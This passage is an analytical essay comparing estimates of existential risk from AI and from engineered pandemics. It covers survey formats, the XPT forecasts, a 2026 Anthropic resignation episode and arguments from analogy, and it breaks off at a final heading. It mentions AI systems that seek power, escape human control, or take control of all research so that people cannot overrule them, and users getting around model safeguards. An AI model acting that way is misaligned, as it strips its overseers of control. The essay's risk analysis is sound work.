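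The general-public survey conducted alongside the XPT suggests that such figures depend heavily on the format in which people give them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted, citing the full report, that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. That difference is enough to turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. People mostly see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where they range from about 5% to 95%, and long odds in lotteries. Another commenter suspected that the very unlikely events offered as examples lowered the answers more than the odds format did.

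An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's own participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format moved the experts' answers by a hundredth as much as the public's, their 3% estimate for extinction from AI would fall to 0.0003%.

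### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study in which members of the League of Women Voters and college students rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year fairly closely. Laypeople could also estimate yearly deaths sensibly when asked, but their risk ratings depended on other factors too.

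Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities and found that two factors explained most of the variation in the ratings. The first is dread, which is high when people feel that they cannot control a hazard, that it could kill many at once, and that its risks and benefits fall on different people. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear weapons scored very high on dread. Genetic technology, listed as "DNA technology", scored near the top on unfamiliarity and above the middle on dread.

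An AI system beyond human control and an engineered pandemic would each seem to fit both descriptions. But in the polls, people who use AI or say they know a lot about it worry more than others, when one would expect them to worry less if unfamiliarity drove the fear. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age explains some of this, since young adults were twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned and probably use the tools more. The pattern doesn't refute Slovic, who compared hazards with each other and not users with non-users, but it makes it hard to dismiss public fear of AI as fear of the unknown.

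### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long post on the social network X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

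Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, then backed Coxon in public. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

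Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about 1 million views for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and over 100 million for Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

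Much of the shock came from learning that researchers make such estimates at all. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people called Hubinger's post either a public-relations disaster or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Those who call it marketing have to explain why a company would advertise that it has no plan. The estimate was also similar to the 10% to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had been giving for years.

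Nolan likewise compares Hubinger's figure with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. The numbers are close, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it covers only the death of everyone within the next ten years. The AI experts in the XPT had given just a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

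### What people heard

Axios attributes the uproar to people hearing the same figure differently. Researchers in a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Almost nobody would board a plane after such a warning.

Each reading is partly right. Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief and isn't based on anything like a drug trial. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" and giving a gut feeling. A listener who takes Hubinger's figure for a test result has misunderstood it, and the figure will probably change a lot as evidence comes in.

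But uncertainty is no reason to lower the figure. A person who says 10% because nobody knows what will happen has already accounted for that uncertainty. The statement about having no plan is a different kind of claim, because it describes the state of Anthropic's work, which Hubinger is in a good position to judge. It would be alarming even without a number.

News outlets changed the estimate when they repeated it. Hubinger had used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when giving the 10% figure. In a television interview carried by TPT, a reporter paraphrased this as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which turned one researcher's estimate into the company's. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, attributed a likelihood of 10% to two Anthropic employees, dropping the "more than" and adding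 a second forecaster.

Sputnik was reporting an online poll that Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Of the Americans who answered, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. It isn't obvious which answer Hubinger would choose. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly tick "small", because it probably won't happen, or "large", because it would be so severe if it did.

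The size of the audience is poor evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's warning also reached people already angry with the industry, since opinion had turned against new data centres early in the year. Forlini (2026) complained that the post left the public anxious and with no idea what to do.

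It is less clear that the episode changed many minds. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above YouGov's earlier figures, but the difference may be partly due to wording, since threatening survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, hardly changed from Quinnipiac's March result. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, although the posts that had caused the alarm were mostly about machines that nobody can control.

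## Whether the estimates measure the same thing

An expert estimate for AI may be higher than one for engineered pandemics because AI is more dangerous, or because the two groups of experts answered different questions. Published estimates often differ in several ways unrelated to the danger itself.

### Severity and time

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The first figure covers one year and the second covers most of a century, so comparing them requires a common time span. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 75 years is 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%, which makes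 biology look considerably more dangerous than AI.

But a catastrophe in the XPT requires about 800 million deaths, some 8,000 times the lower threshold of 100,000. Covid killed far more than 100,000 people but nowhere near 800 million. At the higher threshold, the XPT's biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the ranking reverses, with AI rated four times as likely to cause one.

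Estimates for a single technology can also use different thresholds. Hadshar lists three estimates of catastrophic risk from AI besides the XPT's: about 14%, 5% and 4%. The 14%, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is for AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. The 5%, from the 2008 conference in Oxford, is for a billion deaths by 2100. The 4%, from Metaculus, is for the loss of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Carlsmith's estimate is the highest despite having the earliest deadline, which would be odd if all three were for the same event.

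The conversion from one year to 75 also assumes a constant risk, which the biology experts did not expect. Their 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 only. They thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and a constant 1.5% comes to 68% over 75 years. Better vaccines or tighter controls could lower the yearly risk.

The AI experts' forecasts don't imply a constant risk either. Their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 (0.35%, 5% and 12%) imply an annual risk of roughly 0.04% until 2030, 0.24% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15% after 2050, assuming no catastrophe has happened yet. Spreading the 12% evenly would give about 0.16% a year, which is nearly four times the implied risk for the 2020s and too low for the following two decades.

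A longer horizon can shrink a disagreement. In the survey after the XPT that assumed human-level AI by 2070, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 raised the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk from 6% to 7% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 3%. The superforecasters expected most of the risk to come after 2100, whereas the experts expected nearly all of it before then.

The same thing happened in a smaller project with more extreme participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about AI and worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Over 1,000 years, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Some of that increase comes from a wider definition,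 which added cases where AI kills at least half of humanity and human wellbeing falls sharply. Even so, the sceptics did not think AI was safe, and mostly expected any disaster to come later.

### Which disasters count

The XPT superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. Hadshar adds these to get 1.8% for biology as a whole. The superforecasters' figure for AI was 2.13%, which is about 1.2 times the figure for biology if natural pandemics are included and 2.7 times if they are not.

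The 0.8% figure, which excludes natural pandemics, is the right one for comparing the two technologies, because AI risk has no natural counterpart. A health ministry might reasonably prefer the 1.8% figure, which includes them, because hospitals and vaccines help against both natural and engineered pandemics.

Estimates for AI also cover different routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's covers only systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. The XPT's question was whether AI would "cause" extinction, which could include a person using a well-behaved system to kill people. Someone who fears misuse more than misalignment could therefore give a low answer to Carlsmith's question and a high one to the XPT's.

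### Who answered, and which average

The superforecasters answered both questions, so their ratio of 2.7 compares the same people's views of two dangers. The experts' ratio of four comes from two different professions. If AI experts are by temperament more pessimistic than biorisk experts, or if the organisers happened to recruit the more pessimistic AI experts, the ratio would be high even if the dangers were equal.

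Karger described the experts as a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing to take part, and thought it could be biased in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong. Karger therefore warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' figures, since both could be too high or too low. Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on short-range questions.

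Participants also put more work into their answers on AI, because the matching questions about engineered pathogens were left out of team discussions to avoid information hazards. During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%. Karger was cautious about attributing the drop to the debate, since the news at the time may also have reassured people.

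Nobody knows how a similar debate would have affected the biorisk experts' 1% estimate. According to Williams, their estimate rose slightly between the first survey and the last, while the superforecasters' fell by a factor of about ten. The superforecasters' estimate is probably not very firm, since it moved that far without any discussion of the question.

Even within one group, a single figure can leave out most of the disagreement. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. In biology, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If those annual risks stayed constant for 75 years, the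 cumulative risk would range from 0.4% to 53%.

The choice of average can change the comparison. The biorisk experts' median for extinction was 1%, while the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI therefore looks five times as dangerous if one uses the survey's median and sixteen times if one uses its mean. The second ratio is not a fair comparison because it sets a mean against a median.

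### Counting the same pandemic twice

If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen, released it, and killed a fifth of humanity, the event would be both an engineered pandemic and a misuse of AI. XPT participants counted engineered pathogens among the weapons an AI system might use, and Karger pointed out that people who expect AI to increase biological risk may well give high estimates for both risks.

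The table shows how this affects the total. The 3% and 12% are the XPT experts' medians for catastrophe by 2100. The 1% overlap is invented, and for simplicity the table assumes that only one of these disasters can happen.

| Disaster | Actual chance | Entered under biology | Entered under AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic made without AI | 2% | 2% | |
| Engineered pandemic made with AI | 1% | 1% | 1% |
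| AI catastrophe without a pathogen | 11% | | 11% |
| Total | 14% | 3% | 12% |

Adding the 3% for engineered pandemics to the 12% for AI gives 15%, but the chance of a catastrophe is 14%, because the sum counts the 1% chance of a pandemic made with AI twice. In general, the chance of either catastrophe is the sum of the two probabilities minus the chance that both descriptions apply. The total would be 12% if every engineered pandemic involved AI and 15% if none did.

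The overlap also affects how the two risks compare. AI is six times as dangerous as biology (12% against 2%) if pandemics made with AI count only as AI disasters, but less than four times as dangerous (11% against 3%) if they count only as biological disasters. Classifying such pandemics will become harder as biologists use AI for more of their ordinary work, because AI could then have contributed to almost any engineered pathogen.

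Besides the risk of double counting, another reason to avoid adding up forecasts for separate causes is that the sum can differ from the forecast for all causes together. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for catastrophe from all causes was 9.05%, but their medians for biology, AI, nuclear war and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to only 7.98%. The superforecasters may have allowed for causes that had no question of their own. Medians also don't have to add up to the median for the total, since the middle forecaster on one question may be near the top on another.

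### Accidents and deliberate harm

An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum tries to rank the two risks without estimating either one. It divides each into accidental and deliberate existential catastrophes. An AI system that kills everyone because its makers failed to give it the right goals counts as an accident. The argument has three premises:

1. A biological catastrophe is much less likely to be accidental than deliberate.
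2. A deliberate AI catastrophe is at least as likely as a deliberate biological one.
3. Accidents account for more than 90% of the existential risk from AI.

The conclusion is that AI is more than ten times as risky as biotechnology. Suppose the chance of a deliberate biological catastrophe is 1%. The chance of a deliberate AI catastrophe is then at least 1% (second premise). That is less than a tenth of the total risk from AI (third premise), so the total is more than 10%. Accidents add little to the 1% for biology (first premise). The arithmetic is slightly loose, because if accidents add even 0.1 percentage points, the premises guarantee only a ratio above nine.

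The case for the first premise is that a natural or accidental outbreak would be unlikely to kill everyone. The case for the third is that few people want to kill everyone, while aligning an AI system is hard. The second gets the least support. Its proponent said only that AI seems the more powerful technology, because they thought defending the premise in public would create information hazards. If the conclusion is right, and the risk from AI is more than ten times the risk from biology rather than three times as Ord estimated, then people who care most about the long-term future should work on AI unless they are much better at biology.

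One respondent praised the method but was unsure about the conclusion. It is easier to judge whether an AI disaster would be accidental than how likely one is. Another respondent pointed out that the second premise depends on sufficiently powerful AI arriving in the period under discussion.

In a longer reply, a commenter used made-up numbers, which they didn't find plausible, to show how much the order of arrival could matter. The example assumed that dangerous AI and dangerous biotechnology are equally likely to come first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 95% if AI does and a little over 50% if biotechnology does. Halving each figure gives a contribution of 47.5% from AI and a little over 25% from biotechnology. The ratio is now about two, because biotechnology comes first in half the cases.

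Most sceptics would reject the third premise. Someone who expects developers to keep AI under control will not accept that accidents make up 90% of the risk. If accidental and deliberate AI catastrophes are equally likely, at 1% each, the ratio falls to about two. The second premise also leads to double counting, since a person who kills everyone with a pathogen designed by AI has caused a deliberate catastrophe of both kinds. In the XPT forecasts for extinction, the superforecasters' ratio was 38, which fits the conclusion, but the experts' was three.

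### Whether the numbers have any basis

Matching the definitions would not help if the estimates had no sound basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

Inductive estimates start from a base rate. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these gives any information about whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

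Deducing a risk requires a reliable model. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, even though they have never seen that happen. There is no comparable model for AI. Carlsmith's 14%, for example, is the product of the probabilities of four steps (65% × 80% × 40% × 65%). The multiplication is sound, but the four probabilities are personal judgements.

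That leaves subjective probability, which requires the listener to trust the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at judging very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on about one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

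This result depends on the mix of questions. Suppose every question concerns an unrelated event with a one-in-a-million chance, and the forecaster says 1% each time. If 1% were right, about three of the first 300 events would happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred such questions would therefore be enough to reveal the exaggeration.

Karger and colleagues are testing people in roughly this way, using rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000. The actual figure was about one in 50,000. But people who judge the risk of bee stings well may not judge the risk from AI well, and Karger admitted that it is hard to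 understand how to get from events with a base rate to events without one.

Some of Karger's own results support the critics. The members of the public whose estimates depended heavily on format lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 2% to one in 30 million after seeing the probabilities of some rare events. In the collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the answer to the best short-term question anyone found was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point out of roughly 25. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasts mostly reflect what people already believed.

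Their main complaint, though, is about policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a survey average cannot be that justification. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and do not object to companies or academics using such forecasts. They also doubt that people communicate much by giving a number, and mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist for putting p(doom) at 15%.

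Karger, who commented on a draft of the essay, agrees that officials find it hard to act on a number from a "black box" and want to know the reasons behind it. But Karger still wants the numbers recorded so that people can see how beliefs change, just as economists have surveyed expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Karger advises trying each group's number in the decision. The disagreement doesn't matter if 0.3% and 3% lead to the same answer, but if they don't, the decision-maker has learned that the case is uncertain. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether scientific progress is worth its risks, and the results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used.

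Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position when they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Unlike Karger, they also rule out restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding who must produce evidence, but it does not make the risk any smaller.

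The objection is weaker for engineered pandemics, because forecasters can start from natural outbreaks and laboratory escapes, even though no engineered pathogen has killed a large share of humanity. The risk estimate for synthetic biology may therefore rest on some historical evidence, while the estimate for machine learning has almost none.

### What p(doom) leaves out

Nielsen (*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, 2023) believes that AI poses a serious existential risk but refuses to give a p(doom), calling the concept "badly misleading". A single number hides how much the risk depends on people's choices, which can make disaster almost inevitable or very unlikely, with engineered viruses as well as with AI. Nielsen was frustrated to hear staff at AI companies state their p(doom) as if they could only wait for the outcome, when their own decisions would affect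 it.

Suppose, for example, that the risk is 2% if governments pass a good safety law and 20% if they don't, and that the law has an even chance of passing. The overall probability is then 11%. Someone who hears only that figure cannot tell that the law would lower the risk by 18 percentage points, which is more useful to know.

A warning can also change the outcome. Nielsen imagines someone in the early 1940s publishing a convincing proof that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would then have been much less likely to build them. A high p(doom) may therefore turn out to be wrong because everyone believed it.

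A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point about asteroids. If astronomers were sure that people could deflect any asteroid, the risk of extinction from one would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare, because the low figure assumes that they will. Forecasters can estimate the danger from an asteroid before any human response. The reader argued that they have no such starting point for AI, since it exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable in order to sell it. Engineered pathogens also exist only because people make them. An estimate for either technology therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent a disaster. If forecasters expect more effort on one than on the other, comparing their estimates will not show which is more dangerous by itself.

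An overall probability is still meaningful. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fatal crash for drivers in general, even though it depends on whether they wear seat belts. But a legislator deciding whether to require seat belts needs one estimate with them and another without. Williams lists as a limitation of the XPT that participants had to make their own assumptions about future policy.

Forecasters have begun to ask about the choices directly. In the study that produced the 0.3% figure, experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. Even then, their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies had to stop users from getting around their models' protections and firms that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. For AI more broadly, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters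 for *Conditional Trees* (2024) and turned their views into 75 smaller questions, chosen because the answers would be informative about the overall risk. Such estimates are still subjective, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply to them too. But the difference between 1.25% and 0.4% is more useful to a legislator than either number alone, and an expert whose figures are all somewhat too high may still be right that the two safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk.

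## Arguing from engineered pandemics to AI

Much of the public argument about AI uses comparisons instead of forecasts. Someone points to a danger that people already take seriously, such as an engineered pandemic, and concludes that AI should be treated the same way. Such a comparison can be a good argument or a worthless one, and counting the similarities between the two dangers isn't enough to tell which it is.

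### What makes an analogy work

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The two are alike in some known ways and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that there may be life on other planets because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and several have moons.

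Judging such arguments by the number of similarities would mean accepting absurd ones. The relation "is the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "is the same length as" among lines. In both cases, for example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so, because the logical structure has nothing to do with why swans gather.

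In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse addressed this problem by distinguishing horizontal relations from vertical ones. Horizontal relations are likenesses between source and target; for example, the earth and Mars both have moons. Vertical relations hold within one case, such as a causal link between having a moon and supporting life. Hesse required that the two cases share observable properties, that the vertical relations be causal, and that the target not turn out to lack anything essential in the source. Physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid. By Hesse's standard, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

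Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher, begins with the vertical relation, the connection within the source between the shared features and the inferred feature. He requires this connection to be clear. He also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. Whether a difference is critical therefore depends on the conclusion.

British courts have reasoned this way. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who became ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness might hurt someone, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A court later held engineers liable for the same reason when their negligent repair made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have little in common. Another court refused to apply the principle to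 a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

People sometimes use an analogy only to show that an idea is worth investigating. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in a laboratory, guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and proposed an experiment. Similarly, a comparison with pandemics could justify studying the risk from AI without showing that the risk is high.

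### The priority argument

The best-known comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

The sentence gives no reasons. It has a preamble more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out, but this mostly explains that people find the severest risks hard to raise. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, came closer to an argument in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Hendrycks said that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before Covid, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI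 would not catch the world off guard. The argument might run as follows:

1. Pandemics deserve global priority because they could kill a huge number of people and because early preparation helps.
2. AI could kill at least as many people.
3. Early preparation would help with AI too.

The conclusion is that AI also deserves global priority. The argument meets Bartha's first condition, since the reasons for preparing for pandemics have little to do with germs in particular. The conclusion is also modest, because "alongside" doesn't mean that AI should get as much money as pandemics, and someone who thinks AI is the smaller danger could still sign the statement.

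But the comparison doesn't support its second premise. The fact that a virus can kill millions of people isn't evidence that a computer program can. Someone who puts the risk from AI at effectively zero, as Yann LeCun does, can agree with everything the statement implies about pandemics and still reject it. The analogy helps only people who already think the danger is real and are wondering what to do about it.

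### The permission argument

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Stop Me Before I Kill Again* (2023) responded to the statement with a different comparison, contrasting AI's leaders with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to assess the dangers of their own research. Others have since used this kind of contrast to argue for stopping AI companies.

Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, imagines how someone outside the field would react to an alarming story about a virology laboratory, modelled on recent headlines. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, stresses that real virologists do not behave like this. They follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Axios makes the comparison with an aircraft maker, and adds that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a drug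 or a nuclear reactor either. The argument has three premises:

1. Regulators would stop a biology laboratory or an aircraft maker from going ahead with a project that had a one-in-ten chance of killing a huge number of people.
2. They would do so because of the danger to people who never agreed to it, whatever the technology.
3. Leading AI developers put the chance of disaster from their own technology at about one in ten or higher.

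The conclusion is that governments should stop them from going ahead. For the third premise, supporters can cite Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. They can also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", though that phrase could cover much more than extinction.

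Biology laboratories are a better comparison for AI than airlines. Airline passengers choose to fly, and a crash kills a few hundred people, whereas an escaped pathogen could reach anyone. An AI that people could not control would also endanger people who had never used it. Jacob Coxon wrote in a resignation post, quoted by Axios, that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". If he is right, even the biology comparison understates the danger of AI.

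The first premise is less secure for biology than it looks. Honigsbaum (2026) notes in *Regulate or die!* that the warnings about AI echo an argument over gain-of-function research, which some laboratories still carry out although many people consider it far too risky. If those critics are right, regulators already allow some biologists to take catastrophic risks. Supporters of the permission argument could then argue instead that regulators *should* stop such projects. That is a good premise, but existing practice would no longer support it.

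Aircraft makers must also show that a design is safe before passengers board, even if nobody has proved it dangerous. If that is why regulators would ground the plane, the argument doesn't need the 10% figure, and objections that the figure is guesswork don't weaken it. It would be enough that AI developers cannot show their future systems to be safe.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related comparison, though he doesn't believe the odds. His *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car companies exist. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written after Coxon resigned, Newport doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. He still wanted companies to stop racing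 to build agents that run for days without supervision and have dangerous tools, since these could do enormous harm. Because Newport is a sceptic, his Ford comparison accuses AI companies of inconsistency, on the grounds that they should act on their warnings if they believe them and stop issuing them if they don't.

Ford would sound absurd if it cited less cautious rivals as a reason not to recall a dangerous truck, because a recall protects Ford's drivers whatever other companies sell. An AI company that stops does not protect its customers, or anyone else, from a system that a rival builds. This difference weakens the case for one company stopping alone, but not the case for governments stopping all of them.

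### The rescue argument

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from engineered pandemics, namely that AI should move faster. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) sets out their argument in order to reject it, without naming anyone who holds it:

1. Apart from superintelligent AI, the biggest extinction risk is an engineered plague.
2. An aligned superintelligence could prevent such a plague by developing countermeasures or shutting down dangerous research.
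3. The longer humanity goes without one, the longer it remains exposed.

The argument concludes that people should build superintelligence quickly, despite its risks. It depends on how AI would change the risk from biology, not on any likeness between the two, so it is not really an analogy. Nielsen discusses a milder version. If a cult asked a superintelligent system for a deadly virus, a sceptic might say, humanity would cope by controlling equipment, screening genetic sequences and using the police, and would have superintelligent AI to help too. Nielsen thinks that dealing with problems as they arise works well in the short term but could fail if abilities improve suddenly. Experts can fail to foresee such improvements, as when Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

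The main reply to the rescue argument is that AI would increase the biological danger first. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around this, and at least one competitor will probably have weaker protections. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* treats both problems as minor. The serious problem is that AI speeds up biology as a whole, including for people who never ask it for anything harmful. Suppose scientists working without AI would learn within a century how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, they would know by 2036, and governments would have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

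A commenter objected that this assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not the work of managing it. The commenter's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. With even a short head start, defenders can use it to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The essay answers that the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter here, because the ability to make such a pathogen is close to zero today and can only rise. But knowing how to make a pathogen is not enough to kill everyone if better monitoring and vaccines arrive first. A better answer in the same discussion is that software makers can fix a flaw within days, while nobody knows whether defenders have any such advantage in biology. Another doubt raised there is whether the ability really is close to zero today, since some states may have had it for decades and never wanted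 to use it.

The second premise raises a problem over the longer term. A system that could stop dangerous research everywhere would need control over all or nearly all scientific work, and people could not then easily overrule it. A very fast transition from AI speeding up research to AI controlling everything would minimize the biological danger, but it would also leave the least time to make sure that AI is aligned.

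Governments also have ways to reduce the danger without superintelligence. One commenter suggested steering AI towards narrow uses such as watching for new outbreaks. The heads of three AI companies and over 50 other signatories asked the US Congress for safeguards on the handling of synthetic DNA and RNA, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) note in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that nobody knows how some AI systems will act. This may make some safeguards harder to design, but it is hardly a reason to build more powerful systems sooner.

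Someone who accepts all three premises still has to weigh one risk against the other. The XPT experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, or about 0.13% a decade if the risk is constant. Waiting ten more years for superintelligence would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction from AI, which they put at 3%, to below 2.87%. On Toby Ord's figures for existential catastrophe, a ten-year delay adds 0.34 percentage points of biological risk, so it would have to cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9.66% to compensate. Both calculations favour hurrying by assuming that a superintelligence would end the biological risk completely, but they leave out other dangers that it might also prevent. The rescue argument looks better to someone who thinks that extra time would not make AI any safer.

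### Manheim's case against the comparison

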